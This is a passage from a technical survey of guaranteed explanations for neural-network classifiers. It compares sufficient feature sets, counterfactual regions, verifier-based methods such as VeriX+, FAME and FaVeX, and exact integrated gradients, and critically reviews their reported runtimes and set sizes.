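The 2018 experiments suggest that this computation makes explanations only modestly smaller. On tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features and networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units, minimal sets contained 60.5% of the features on average. Minimum sets contained 52.6%, but the program could compute them for all the samples in only some of the datasets. For a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, a minimal set had 11.4 features on average and took 0.06 seconds, while a minimum set had 9.4 and took 2.9 seconds. For the digit images, a minimal set covered 64% of the pixels and took about 53 seconds, and the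 program found no minimum set within an hour.

### What a radius takes from the guarantee

Most later work on images limits how far each free feature can move, which makes the sets smaller and the queries easier. But the guarantee then holds only while those features stay close to their current values.

In the example, x1 alone is sufficient when features can move by at most 0.5. But if x2 falls by 0.6, from 0.8 to 0.2, the score is −0.1 and the class is "no", even though x1 hasn't moved. The explanation must therefore include the radius, because someone who read only "x1 guarantees the class" would be wrong about this input.

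Wu and colleagues show how much the explanation for a handwritten 0 depends on the radius. As they lower the radius from 100% of the brightness range to 5%, more pixels become free, and at 1% no pixel needs to be fixed. They suggest colouring each pixel by the radius at which it becomes free, which seems better than presenting a single set because the reader can see how the explanation changes with the radius.

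A small radius also limits what the counterfactuals can show. The VeriX paper illustrates its digit explanations with strokes that, if added or removed, would turn a 2 into a 7 or a 0. But most of its digit experiments limit pixel changes to 5%, so a black pixel can become only a very dark grey. A person would almost certainly still read the computed counterfactuals as a 2. They show where the network is sensitive to slight changes, which is useful for judging its robustness but less useful for understanding how it tells digits apart.

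### VeriX and VeriX+

VeriX runs the deletion algorithm with Marabou, a complete verifier, and starts with the least sensitive pixels. It measures a pixel's sensitivity by setting it to zero or inverting it and recording how much the network's confidence changes. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 10 units, this order gave sets averaging 181 of the 784 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order. The times were similar, at 175 seconds per image for the sensitivity order and 157 for the random order. For traffic signs with a limit of 0.5%, the order helped much less, giving sets of 357 pixels compared with 384.

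Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, a sampling method that looks for parts of an image that almost guarantee the class. Anchors took 13 seconds per digit and returned 495 pixels. When the researchers laid 1,000 other images over the pixels outside each explanation, only 37 of Anchors' 100 digit explanations held every time. VeriX guarantees that its explanations hold for every change within its 5% limit. The comparison is unfair to Anchors, because laying another image over the pixels changes them by far more than 5%. The paper doesn't report how VeriX's explanations would do in the same test.

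The running time depends heavily on the network and the radius. With a limit of 3%, tripling the number of ReLU units from 20 to 60 raised the average time per digit from 161 to 616 seconds. For a traffic-sign network with convolutional layers, the time was 12,935 seconds, about three and a half hours. A similar network with smaller second-layer filters took 854 seconds with a limit of 0.5%, so the radius probably accounts for much of the difference.

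A verifier that uses only bound propagation is faster but less precise. When Wu and colleagues replaced Marabou with DeepPoly, the time per digit fell from 175 to 106 seconds, but the average set grew from 181 to 331 pixels. These sets are still sufficient but not guaranteed to be minimal, because the algorithm fixes every pixel for which the verifier cannot complete a proof. For traffic signs, set size and time changed little, presumably because bound propagation could resolve most queries at the small radius of 0.5%.

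*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeriX+, which keeps the same definition and improves the search in several ways. For each pixel, it uses bound propagation to estimate how low the predicted class's score could fall if only that pixel changed within the radius, then orders the pixels by these estimates. This ordering is more relevant than one based on inverting pixels, because the guarantee covers only changes within the radius.

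VeriX+ also frees pixels in batches. It splits the ordered list in two and checks whether it can free the whole first half. If it can, one query replaces hundreds; if not, it splits that half again. This finds the same set as one-by-one deletion in that order. Batching needs only two queries when every pixel can be free, but it needs more queries than deletion when every pixel has to stay fixed. Within each query, VeriX+ tests the most likely rival classes first, because the query ends once it finds one that can replace the prediction.

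The following averages come from the first 100 test images for each network, leaving out images where the empty set was already sufficient. The limit was 5% for digits and 1% for traffic signs and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Network | Pixels in image | VeriX: pixels | VeriX: seconds | VeriX+: pixels | VeriX+: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 784 | 187 | 92 | 180 | 28 |
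| Digits, convolutional | 784 | 106 | 439 | 101 | 42 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 1,024 | 529 | 615 | 334 | 150 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 1,024 | 569 | 1,898 | 356 | 251 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1,024 | 589 | 438 | 466 | 239 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1,024 | 665 | 1,617 | 554 | 371 |

The speed-ups range from about two to ten times. A variant based on QuickXplain, an older algorithm for finding minimal sets of constraints, took somewhat longer. It found smaller sets for traffic signs with the old pixel order, but with the new order its sets were less than one pixel smaller on average.

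All six networks, however, have only 20 ReLU units. The convolutional layers have no activation function, so they are linear and add no on/off states. Twenty units allow about a million on/off patterns, which is few by the standards of verification, yet a single explanation still takes between half a minute and six minutes. The sets for the CIFAR-10 photographs cover about half the image, even though the other pixels can change by only 1%.

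### A counterfactual that holds for a whole region

A counterfactual is a single point, and people who act on it seldom reach that exact point. A loan applicant who raises their income to the suggested level may have a different savings balance by then. The 2026 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues extends the counterfactual to allow for such differences, combining the two kinds of set in three steps.

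1. Find a minimal contrastive set. Start with every feature free, then fix them again one by one as long as some input with another class remains. Keep the last such input as the witness.
2. Treat the witness as the input to explain, and find a minimal sufficient set for its class.
3. Report which features to change and to what values, which features to hold at their current values, and which ones can take any value.

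The sufficient set in step 2 always contains every feature from step 1. If it left one out, that feature could return to its original value without undoing the change of class. A smaller group of changes would then have been enough, so the contrastive set would not have been minimal. The second step can therefore skip those features, and the whole procedure needs at most about two queries per feature.

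In the running example, one witness for {x1} over the full range is (0.4, 0.8, 0.4), which has a score of −0.1 and so the class "no". x2 has to stay at 0.8, because raising it to 1 could bring the score to 0.3. x3 can take any value, because raising it only lowers the score. The explanation is therefore that lowering x1 to 0.4 and keeping x2 at 0.8 makes the class "no" whatever x3 is. If the witness has x1 = 0.2 instead, x2 can vary too, since the score cannot rise above −0.1. A witness further from the class boundary leaves more features free, so the paper adds an optional step that uses the solver to find a witness with a larger margin.

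Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 21 tabular datasets with 7 to 60 features and explained 3,755 predictions. Each network had hidden layers of 16 and 8 units and between 273 and 1,121 parameters. Features could take any value from 0 to 1, so the guarantees hold across that whole range, not only near the input being explained. A mixed-integer solver finished every case on a single laptop thread.

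| Result for the ReLU networks | Mean size | Median size | Mean seconds | Median seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal contrastive set | 2.1 | 1 | 0.064 | 0.033 |
| Minimal sufficient set for the original input | 19.7 | 15 | 0.238 | 0.075 |
| Counterfactual with its guarantee | 22.6 | 19 | 0.310 | 0.076 |

The slowest complete explanation took 27.7 seconds, about 90 times the mean. The first step averaged 28 solver calls and the second 25, but the second took most of the time. This is probably because more of its calls require proving that no input of another class exists, which tends to be harder than finding one.

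The size in the last row includes about two features to change and 20.6 to hold. On average, only 17.4% of the features are free. In 21.8% of cases none are, so the guarantee covers only the witness. The optional step raised the free share to 22.2% and lowered the share of such cases to 11.8%, taking 4 milliseconds on average. The free share varies widely between datasets. It was 81% for an artificial logic problem with nine features, even without the optional step, but only 4% for sonar signals with 60 features.

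The paper compares these counterfactuals with three methods that return a single point. DiCE samples many candidates and then tries to undo unnecessary changes, Growing Spheres samples in increasingly large shells around the input, and the method of Wachter and colleagues balances staying close to the input against reaching the desired prediction. The next table covers the ReLU networks.

| Method | Predictions with a confirmed counterfactual | Features changed, mean | Cases where the guaranteed method changes no more features | Mean seconds |
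|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 3,755 | 2.1 | 79.9% | 0.408 |
| Growing Spheres | 3,692 | 9.8 | 97.2% | 27.550 |
| Wachter | 3,357 | 20.1 | 99.7% | 4.163 |
| Ignatiev and colleagues | 3,755 | 2.1 | – | 0.310 |

The gap to Wachter's method is wide but not very informative, because that method minimises the total amount of change, not the number of features changed. DiCE is a better comparison. On average it changes almost exactly as many features as the guaranteed method, and in a fifth of the cases it changes fewer. It can change fewer because the guaranteed method looks for a minimal contrastive set, from which no feature can be dropped, and such a set isn't always the smallest possible. On a dataset of DNA sequences, DiCE changed 4.2 features on average and the guaranteed method 6.1.

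Computing a sufficient set for the point DiCE returns also adds the guarantee to its answer. This gave regions of almost the same size, with 22.1% of the features free, and took 0.66 seconds on average, compared with 0.39 for the guaranteed method with its optional step. In 9.2% of the cases, the sufficient set left out some of the features DiCE had changed, so those changes were unnecessary. The new method's advantage over DiCE is therefore fairly small on these networks.

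Neither kind of result is necessarily a nearest counterfactual. The contrastive search limits which features change but not how far they move, so it may propose moving a single feature across its entire range. Ignatiev and colleagues also tried listing every counterfactual that changes the fewest features, which is closer to how philosophers have defined counterfactual statements. They did this only for tree ensembles, where each feature has finitely many relevant intervals. The lists had up to 17,697 entries, and 428 of the 3,755 runs had not finished after five minutes.

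### Do twenty features help a reader?

The datasets in this experiment have about 27 features per prediction, and the average minimal sufficient set contains 19.7 of them. This means that about seven features don't matter as long as the other twenty keep their values. For the spam data, the counterfactual with its guarantee fixes about 42 of 57 features before the optional step. Most people probably couldn't use a list that long, even if every item were correct.

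A better search wouldn't shorten these lists much. By the duality, any feature that can overturn the prediction alone belongs to every sufficient set, including the minimum ones. The median contrastive set in these experiments had just one feature. If many features can each change the class when free to take any value, every sufficient set has to be long. The length then depends on the network and the range of allowed values, which fits the small difference between minimal and minimum sets in 2018.

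A contrastive explanation is easier to read than a sufficient set. A person can check a short statement such as "Lower x2 to 0.1 and the class becomes 'no'" and perhaps act on it, and computing it took about a quarter of the time needed to compute a sufficient set. A longer list could show which features must stay fixed, for anyone who needs the full guarantee.

Large sets may still be useful to a program that only counts the pixels in them. Wu and colleagues found that VeriX+ needed an average of 177 pixels for digits the network classified correctly and 399 for digits it got wrong. On samples with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, a simple classifier that used the set's size and the network's confidence could tell them apart 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs. Size also separated digits from unrelated images better than confidence did. But computing the set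 takes half a minute or more, while getting the confidence takes a single run of the network. The paper leaves it to future work to test whether people find the explanations useful.

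## Can guaranteed feature sets be found in larger networks?

VeriX+ takes up to six minutes to explain one image for a network with only 20 ReLU units. Four methods from 2025 and 2026 handle larger networks, including one with about 230,000 units. They give the verifier or solver easier queries, and most also leave some queries unanswered.

### What a timeout does to the guarantee

The deletion algorithm frees a feature only after a proof, so if the verifier runs out of time and returns "unknown", the feature stays fixed. Fixing another feature only removes inputs from the set that the guarantee has to cover, so the final feature set is sufficient however often the verifier times out, provided that its proofs are correct.

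Minimality is harder to guarantee, because the program must find a counterexample to show that the set needs a feature, and a timeout doesn't produce one. In the one-input network from the previous section, with the score 1.1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, the empty set is sufficient, but interval arithmetic can't prove it. A program that relies on intervals therefore keeps x fixed and returns {x}, which guarantees the class but isn't minimal. If the verifier never proved anything, the program would return every feature of every input, which would be sufficient but useless as an explanation.

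According to Boumazouza and colleagues, guaranteeing that a feature set is sufficient requires only a sound verifier, meaning one that never certifies a false statement. Guaranteeing that the set is also minimal requires the verifier to be complete as well, meaning it can certify every true statement.

### Explaining a smaller network first

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues run the deletion algorithm on a reduced copy of the network. Their program computes the range of each unit's output over the inputs under consideration. It then removes a group of units and turns the next layer's constants into intervals that cover anything those units could have contributed. The reduced network outputs an interval for each class, and the original network's score for that class always lies inside it. If the predicted class's interval lies above those of all its rivals, the original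 network also predicts that class for every input under consideration.

If the intervals overlap, the result is inconclusive. Suppose we replace the unit ReLU(−x) in the one-input network with its range, 0 to 1. At x = 1, the reduced network's score can be anything from −0.9 to 0.1, so the proof fails. The program then runs the original network at x = 1 and gets 0.1, so the class hasn't changed and the failure was a false alarm. It puts some of the removed units back and repeats the query. If the original network's class had changed, the feature would have had to stay fixed. In the experiments, the program starts with 10% of the units and adds another 10% after each false alarm, until it is using the full network.

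These are the average times per image.

| Images | Network | Largest change per pixel | Full network only | Reduced networks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,400 sigmoid units, about 400,000 parameters | 0.01 | 208 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU units, about 4.2 million parameters | 0.001 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| Traffic signs | Sigmoid units, about 600,000 parameters | 0.01 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

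The time savings are 41%, 36% and 56%. They come from queries running faster with fewer units. For traffic signs, the average query took 1.9 seconds with 10% of the units and 15.7 seconds with 90%. The paper doesn't name the hardware, so the absolute times are hard to compare with those of other methods.

Bassan and colleagues also stopped both versions early, after 100 seconds for digits, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for traffic signs. The resulting sets had 204, 308 and 231 pixels with reduced networks, compared with 409, 449 and 502 without them. All of these sets are sufficient, but they still contain pixels that the program had not yet tried to free, so the difference in size mostly reflects speed. Using one reduced size throughout worked less well. For digits, it gave 507 pixels with 10% of the units, 286 with 50% and 373 with 90%. The smallest networks left too many queries undecided,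 and the largest were too slow.

Two of the three networks use sigmoid units, which replace ReLU with a smooth S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Many of these units stay close to 0 or 1 over the whole range of inputs, which makes them easy to merge. The method helped less with ReLU versions of the same networks. It reduced the sets from 440 to 380 pixels for digits, with a limit of 20 seconds, and from 849 to 701 pixels for traffic signs, with a limit of 2,000 seconds. The comparison with the sigmoid networks is rough because these time limits were shorter. On three CIFAR-10 networks of increasing size, the method cut computing time by 29%, 25% and 29%, so the saving did not grow with network size.

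The difference is much larger on TaxiNet, a benchmark in which a network estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. Bassan and colleagues needed 36 seconds per explanation for a convolutional network, while Wu and colleagues had reported 8,815 seconds for VeriX. Reduced networks cut the time by at most 56% in the controlled comparisons, so most of this difference must have another cause, such as a different verifier or machine.

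The paper proves that the method ends with the same minimal set as ordinary deletion in the same order, assuming the verifier can settle every query on the full network. The experiments use a verifier called CORA, and the paper describes enclosing the possible outputs in a set that may be larger than necessary. Some pixels may therefore have stayed fixed even though no counterexample was found, so the sets are probably minimal only to the extent that the enclosures were tight enough.

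Guaranteed sets are sufficient by definition, but Bassan and colleagues found that the sets produced by sampling methods usually were not. Sets from Anchors were sufficient for 25% of digits, 3% of CIFAR-10 images and 17% of traffic signs. For SIS, another sampling method, the figures were 22%, 0% and 6%. Anchors was fast, however, taking only about a second per image. The guaranteed sets also seem to be in more sensible places. For traffic signs, 93% of their pixels fell within the area that the dataset marks as the sign, compared with 60% for Anchors.

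### Freeing many features with one calculation

Each query takes less computation on a reduced network, but the program still frees one feature at a time, since features that pass the test separately may change the class when freed together. FAME, a method by Boumazouza and colleagues, can free several at once by using the linear functions that bound propagation produces. For each rival class, one of these functions gives a lower limit on the predicted class's lead over that rival for every input in the range. Because the features' effects add up in a linear function, a program can free any group of features whose worst effects total less than the lead.

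Take the running example with changes of up to 0.5. Standard linear bounds give

f ≥ 2.286·x1 + 2·x2 − 0.286·x3 − 2.786

for every input in the range. At (1, 0.8, 0.4) the right-hand side is 0.986, which is the budget. In the worst direction, a change of 0.5 costs 1.143 for x1, 1 for x2 and 0.143 for x3, so only x3 fits. With two classes, the best strategy is to free the cheapest features until the budget runs out. With more classes, each rival has its own budget, and finding the largest group is an NP-hard knapsack problem. FAME uses a greedy rule instead, which always picks the feature whose largest share of any budget is smallest. In a single round, the greedy rule left only six to nine more features fixed, on average, than an exact solver did, and it was about ten times as fast.

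The bound above is pessimistic because it allows all three features to move at once. FAME recomputes the bounds for narrower ranges, in which only a limited number of features can change besides those already free. It repeats this until it can free no more groups, then tests the remaining features one by one. In the example, one of these tests lets x2 and x3 move while x1 stays at 1. h2 cannot switch on, the bound becomes exact, and the lowest score is 0.1, so x2 is free as well. The result is {x1}, the smallest sufficient set for this range.

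The main experiments compare FAME with VeriX+ on an Apple M2 Pro with 16 GB of memory. Pixels could change by up to 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. The last columns show the results of running FAME first and then using VeriX+ to make the sets minimal.

| Network | VeriX+: size | VeriX+: seconds | FAME: size | FAME: seconds | Both: size | Both: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 | 224 | 13.7 |
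| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 | 114 | 33.8 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 | 333 | 9.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 | 322 | 138.1 |

FAME's best result was on the convolutional traffic-sign network, where it was 25 times as fast and its sets were slightly smaller. A set not proven minimal can be smaller than a minimal one because the size of a minimal set depends on the order in which features are freed.

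The paper says that FAME "consistently produces smaller explanations", but in its own table the sets for the fully connected traffic-sign network are about 6% larger than those of VeriX+. For the same network, a single round of freeing left 243 features fixed on average, while the refined version left 333, although refinement should only free more features. The two averages may cover different images.

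Most of the speedup comes from skipping the proof of minimality. With that proof included, the time for the convolutional traffic-sign network falls only from 185 to 138 seconds, and the time for the fully connected digit network hardly changes. The paper describes its networks as medium to large, but these four come from the VeriX+ paper and have 20 ReLU units each, with at most about 31,000 parameters.

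FAME's own sets are nearly minimal on networks this small. When VeriX+ continued from them, it removed an average of only 0.7 features for the fully connected digit network and 8.6 for the convolutional one. Boumazouza and colleagues report a much larger average "distance to minimality" for these networks, 44 and 104 features. Those figures match the table's count of features that remained undecided after a quick search for counterexamples, so they are probably upper limits on the distance. For the convolutional traffic-sign network, about 220 features were undecided, and VeriX+ removed none of them.

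FAME was also tested on ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Its layer sizes imply about 6,000 ReLU units and a little over 100,000 parameters. The test, reported in an appendix, allowed pixel changes of up to 2/255 and ran on an Nvidia A100 graphics card. One round of freeing took 51 seconds and freed 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average. With repeated refinement, FAME freed 476 pixels in 32 minutes. The paper reports only 241 freed pixels for the full procedure, even though that procedure adds a step that should only free more. Here too, the averages may cover different images. Depending on which figure is right, the explanation contains about 548 or 783 pixels. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on this network, so there is no measure of how many of those pixels are unnecessary.

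### Reusing the previous query

De Palma and colleagues build on the fact that consecutive queries in the deletion algorithm are almost identical, since each usually adds one feature to those that can vary. Their algorithm, FaVeX, begins like VeriX+, trying to free features in batches and halving a batch when the proof fails. Batch queries get a tenth of the normal time limit. Once FaVeX reaches a single feature it can't free, it tests the rest of the features one at a time, because long runs of freeable features are rare after that point.

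FaVeX also stores the verifier's final list of on/off cases from branch and bound and starts the next query from that list, unless it has grown too long.

The search for counterexamples also starts from the previous result. In the running example with changes of up to 0.5, freeing x1 leads the search to (0.5, 0.8, 0.4), where the score is 0.1. To test x2, FaVeX keeps x1 at 0.5 and changes only x2, which gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) and a score of −0.5. To test x3, it goes back to (0.5, 0.8, 0.4) and changes only x3, which gives (0.5, 0.8, 0.9) and a score of −0.3. Each search covers a small part of the allowed range but starts close to a change of class.

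De Palma and colleagues measured how much time each idea saves, using the same verifier throughout on one Nvidia RTX 6000 or 8000 graphics card and six processor cores. For a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLU units and about 157,000 parameters, an explanation took 688 seconds when features were tested one at a time and 477 with the halving of VeriX+. Stored cases reduced this to 275 seconds, the restricted search to 55, and the permanent switch to single features to 30. Every version produced sets averaging 287 features. Across five tests on networks with 20 or 100 units, FaVeX was 3 to 16 times as fast as halving alone.

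### Features that stay unknown

The two larger networks in the FaVeX paper are convolutional. CNN-3 has about 24,600 ReLU units and 218,000 parameters, and CNN-7 has about 230,000 units and 17.2 million parameters. These counts are for CIFAR-10 images, and the versions for digit images should have somewhat fewer units because those images are smaller. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, the ordinary approach found no counterexamples on these networks, so every feature in the explanation was there only because the verifier had run out of time.

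De Palma and colleagues therefore propose verifier-optimal explanations, which sort the features into three groups. The verifier proves that the invariant features can all vary together without changing the class. A feature is counterfactual if the verifier finds that the class can change when that feature varies along with the invariant ones, and unknown if it finds neither a proof nor a counterexample. The explanation consists of the counterfactual and unknown features.

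The main change is that, after a timeout, the new approach lets the feature keep varying in all later queries, whereas the ordinary approach fixes it at its current value. This gives the search a larger space to cover, and it starts to find counterexamples. The table gives averages over ten images for CNN-3 and only three for CNN-7.

| Network and images | Largest change | Ordinary: unknown | Ordinary: minutes | New: counterfactual | New: unknown | New: minutes |
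|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, digits | 0.25 | 248 | 45 | 160 | 94 | 10 |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 461 | 150 | 210 | 252 | 19 |
| CNN-7, digits | 0.25 | 452 | 239 | 207 | 249 | 74 |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 731 | 425 | 467 | 266 | 109 |

The explanations are less than 3% larger than before and take much less time to compute, but between 36% and 55% of their features are still unknown. With CNN-7, the complete explanation for a digit image covers 457 of its 784 pixels.

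The invariant features keep their full guarantee. The counterfactual label is weaker than a counterexample in the deletion algorithm, because it doesn't prove that the explanation needs the feature. The unknown features also vary when the class changes, and they might have been able to change it without the new feature, in a way the verifier missed. If no features are unknown, the label does prove that the feature is needed, and the new definition is the same as ordinary minimality.

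Letting unknown features vary also makes later proofs harder. If the verifier fails to settle a query and the program then lets another feature vary too, the verifier is unlikely to find a proof for the larger group, because that proof would also settle the earlier query. Few features can become invariant after the first timeout, so the order in which they are tested matters. FaVeX starts with the features whose changes leave the predicted class with the largest guaranteed lead over its rivals.

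The improvements that worked well on small networks help less on larger ones. For CNN-7, FaVeX took 74 minutes per digit, compared with 133 when testing one feature at a time. For CIFAR-10 images, it took 109 minutes, compared with 114. Storing cases gave almost no benefit. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the number of units, which makes a split that helps with one query unlikely to help with the next. VeriX+'s halving method was slower than testing features one at a time, because most batches contained a feature that had to be kept.

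### Explanations in the shape of a region

A sufficient set describes a box, in which each free feature has its own independent interval. A box can't express a condition such as "x1 and x2 must add up to more than 1.25". *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) describes how to compute explanations that can express such conditions.

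Their program writes two formulas. One fixes the input's feature values, and the other describes the network and specifies that the class is different. A logic solver proves that the two formulas contradict each other. From the proof, the program derives a Craig interpolant, a condition on the features that is looser than the input's exact values but still rules out any other class. The interpolant describes a region around the input where the class is certain. The method needs only one proof, whereas deletion needs a query for every feature or batch of features.

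An earlier version of this method never finished for networks with more than four layers, because the solver has to consider two cases for each ReLU unit. Kolárik and colleagues use the activation pattern to reduce the number of cases. One option, guiding, has the solver try each unit's actual state first. This cannot make the explanation wrong, and they report that it improves both speed and generality in practice. Another option, fixing, considers only the actual state and adds the condition for that state to the explanation. A hybrid version searches for a similar input with a different class and fixes only the units whose state is the same for both inputs.

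Fixing both units in the running example can give the explanation

x3 ≤ x1 and x1 + x2 > 1.25

The first condition keeps h2 off, and the second keeps h1 on and makes the score positive. Every input that meets both conditions has the class "yes", including (0.9, 0.6, 0.5), where all three features differ from the original. The sufficient set {x1, x2} covers only inputs with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.8.

If the program fixes every unit, the explanation lies inside a single linear region. The most general explanation of this kind then follows directly from the local affine map and the region's borders, without a logic solver. It consists of one inequality per hidden unit and one per rival class. A solver can still help find a simpler condition, and it is needed when some units remain open, as in the hybrid version.

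In their main tests, Kolárik and colleagues used fully connected networks with 50 units per layer and up to 14 layers for images, or at most about 700 ReLU units and 190,000 parameters, and networks with up to eight layers for two medical datasets with 13 and 15 features. They explained 100 inputs per dataset on a 64-thread AMD processor with 256 GB of memory, with limits of 5 to 15 minutes per explanation. The hybrid version was usually the fastest or second fastest. Fixing every unit was fastest for the medical data and traffic signs, but it often timed out on deeper networks for digits and CIFAR-10 because the solver's linear arithmetic became too slow. In further tests with 200 units per layer, explanations were much harder to compute, and more of the methods timed out at some network sizes.

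The new versions were much faster than VeriX on all three image datasets, where VeriX's number of queries grows with the number of pixels. On the heart-attack data, which has only 13 features, VeriX was slightly faster than all of them. Kolárik and colleagues could not get VeriX+ to run on their networks and left a comparison with the reduced networks of Bassan and colleagues to future work. Their results therefore don't show an advantage over these later methods, which are faster than VeriX.

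For heart-attack networks with one to four layers, fixing every unit surprisingly produced explanations that contained the corresponding ones from the guided version. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that interpolation generalises better when the constraints are simpler. For this test, they used a cautious form of interpolation that stays close to the input. With looser forms, the explanations often overlapped without either containing the other.

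These explanations are formulas that can be too long for anyone to read. They can take up megabytes, while those of VeriX take kilobytes. That size is plausible, since with 700 fixed units and 784 pixels, the conditions for the units alone contain about half a million coefficients. Kolárik and colleagues therefore pass the formula to other programs that draw pictures from it. One program finds in a few seconds how far a digit's pixels can darken while the formula still guarantees the class. The method keeps a sound guarantee and captures relations between features, but it doesn't provide the short list of features that made sufficient sets attractive.

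### How much depends on the radius and the training

Region formulas need no radius, although the states of the fixed units limit where they apply. The other three methods all limit how far each pixel can change, and most of those limits are tiny. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, and the limit of 0.001 that Bassan and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 is about a quarter of a step. Their CIFAR-10 guarantee therefore covers only changes too small for an ordinary image file to record.

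The radius also has a large effect on the results. For digits, Bassan and colleagues obtained sets of 59 pixels in 53 seconds with a radius of 0.007, and 219 pixels in 110 seconds with a radius of 0.012. Increasing the radius by about 70% made the explanation almost four times as large.

De Palma and colleagues use much larger limits on much larger networks, but CNN-3 and CNN-7 had certified training, which adjusts a network's weights so that a verifier can prove its predictions stable. The training covered changes of up to 0.2 for digits and 2/255 for CIFAR-10, and the explanations use limits somewhat higher for digits and much higher for CIFAR-10. At or below the training limits, the verifier could probably let every pixel change for many images, leaving nothing to explain. The only networks in the paper with standard training have 20 or 100 ReLU units. ResNet-2B, the largest network in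 the FAME experiments, was also trained against small changes, up to the same limit that its explanations use.

The two sets of CIFAR-10 experiments suggest how much training matters. Bassan and colleagues lowered their limit to 0.001 because they found that their network, which has about 4.2 million parameters, was not very robust. CNN-7 has four times as many parameters, yet FaVeX could work with a limit of 16/255, about 60 times as large. The verifiers and architectures differ too, so training may not explain the whole gap. Still, the FaVeX results for 230,000 units are weak evidence about an ordinarily trained network of the same size.

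## Can a score be divided exactly among the features?

Sufficient sets and region formulas guarantee a class, but they don't measure how much each feature added to the score. Integrated gradients and Shapley values do, and a program can compute both exactly for a ReLU network, though the amount of computation differs greatly. Integrated gradients require one gradient for each linear piece of the network along the line from the baseline to the input, usually a few thousand in total. Shapley values require the score for every subset of the features, unless the program finds a way to handle many subsets at once.

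### Adding up the pieces of a line

Let t be the fraction of the way from the baseline, (0, 0, 0), to the running example's input, (1, 0.8, 0.4). On this line, the slopes change only at t = 5/9, where h1 switches on. This gives the shares of 0.889, 0.711 and 0 at the start of the report.

A baseline of (0, 0, 1) produces more pieces, because h2 is on at the start.

| Part of the line | Units on | Slopes | Length |
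|---|---|---|---|
| t from 0 to 5/9 | h2 | (1, 0, −1) | 0.556 |
| t from 5/9 to 5/8 | h1 and h2 | (3, 2, −1) | 0.069 |
| t from 5/8 to 1 | h1 | (2, 2, 0) | 0.375 |

A feature's share is its total change times the sum of slope × length over the pieces:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · Σ_m (t_m − t_{m−1}) · a_{m,i}

where a_{m,i} is the slope in feature i on piece m, which runs from t_{m−1} to t_m. The shares are now 1.514, 0.711 and 0.375. They add up to 2.6, the difference between the score of 1.1 and the new baseline's score of −1.5. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) derives this identity for every continuous function made of linear pieces. With this baseline x3 has a positive share, since its fall from 1 to 0.4 helped to switch h2 off.

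Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, presented the first method for computing integrated gradients exactly. Their algorithm, ExactLine, finds the pieces one layer at a time. If a first-layer unit receives the value q at the baseline and r at the input, that value changes at a constant rate along the line, so it can cross zero only once, at t = q / (q − r). For h1 that is −1 / −1.8 = 5/9, and for h2 with the second baseline it is 1 / 1.6 = 5/8. The algorithm sorts these crossings and cuts the line at each one. Within each piece, the values received by the next layer's units also change at a constant rate, so the same calculation works with the ends of the piece in place of the ends of the line. After the last layer, the algorithm computes one gradient in the middle of each piece to complete the sum.

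With l layers of d units, the number of pieces along a line can reach the order of d^l. This is exponential in the depth but, for a fixed depth, polynomial in the width, whereas a full-dimensional set of inputs can meet 2^d patterns in a single layer. Trained networks seem to stay far below even d^l. In the expression N^d / d! from the counts of linear regions, d is the number of inputs rather than the width. On a line d = 1, so the expression equals N, or about one piece per unit.

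The sum is exact for a logit. A probability is curved within each piece, so constant slopes are not enough. With two classes, there is still a closed form, which divides the change in probability over each piece in proportion to the features' contributions to the change in f. From the zero baseline, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.378 to 0.750. The whole rise happens on the second piece, where x1 and x2 contribute in the ratio 5 to 4, so x1 gets 0.207 and x2 gets 0.166. These contributions add up to the actual change, unlike the tangent-based ones that Re3 reports.

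### What sampled versions get wrong

Most software takes the gradient at evenly spaced points instead. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using enough points for the shares to add up to roughly the right total. That check can pass while the individual shares are wrong, because errors in different features cancel. With ten points, the first at the baseline (0, 0, 1), the total is 2.56, only 1.5% too low, but x2 gets 0.64 instead of 0.711, and x3 gets 0.42 instead of 0.375.

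Sotoudeh and Thakur measured this error on three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 photographs, with a black image as the baseline. They first applied the usual check on the total and compared the result with the exact values. Then they counted how many gradients each sampling method needs to come within 5% of the exact values and stay there. The left sum takes the gradient at the start of each interval, and the trapezoidal rule averages the gradients at its two ends.

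| Network | Error when the total looks right | Gradients for the exact values | Left sum, for 5% error | Trapezoidal rule, for 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25% | 2,583 | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 24% | 3,579 | 150 | 92 |
| Big | 45% | 14,065 | 269 | 223 |

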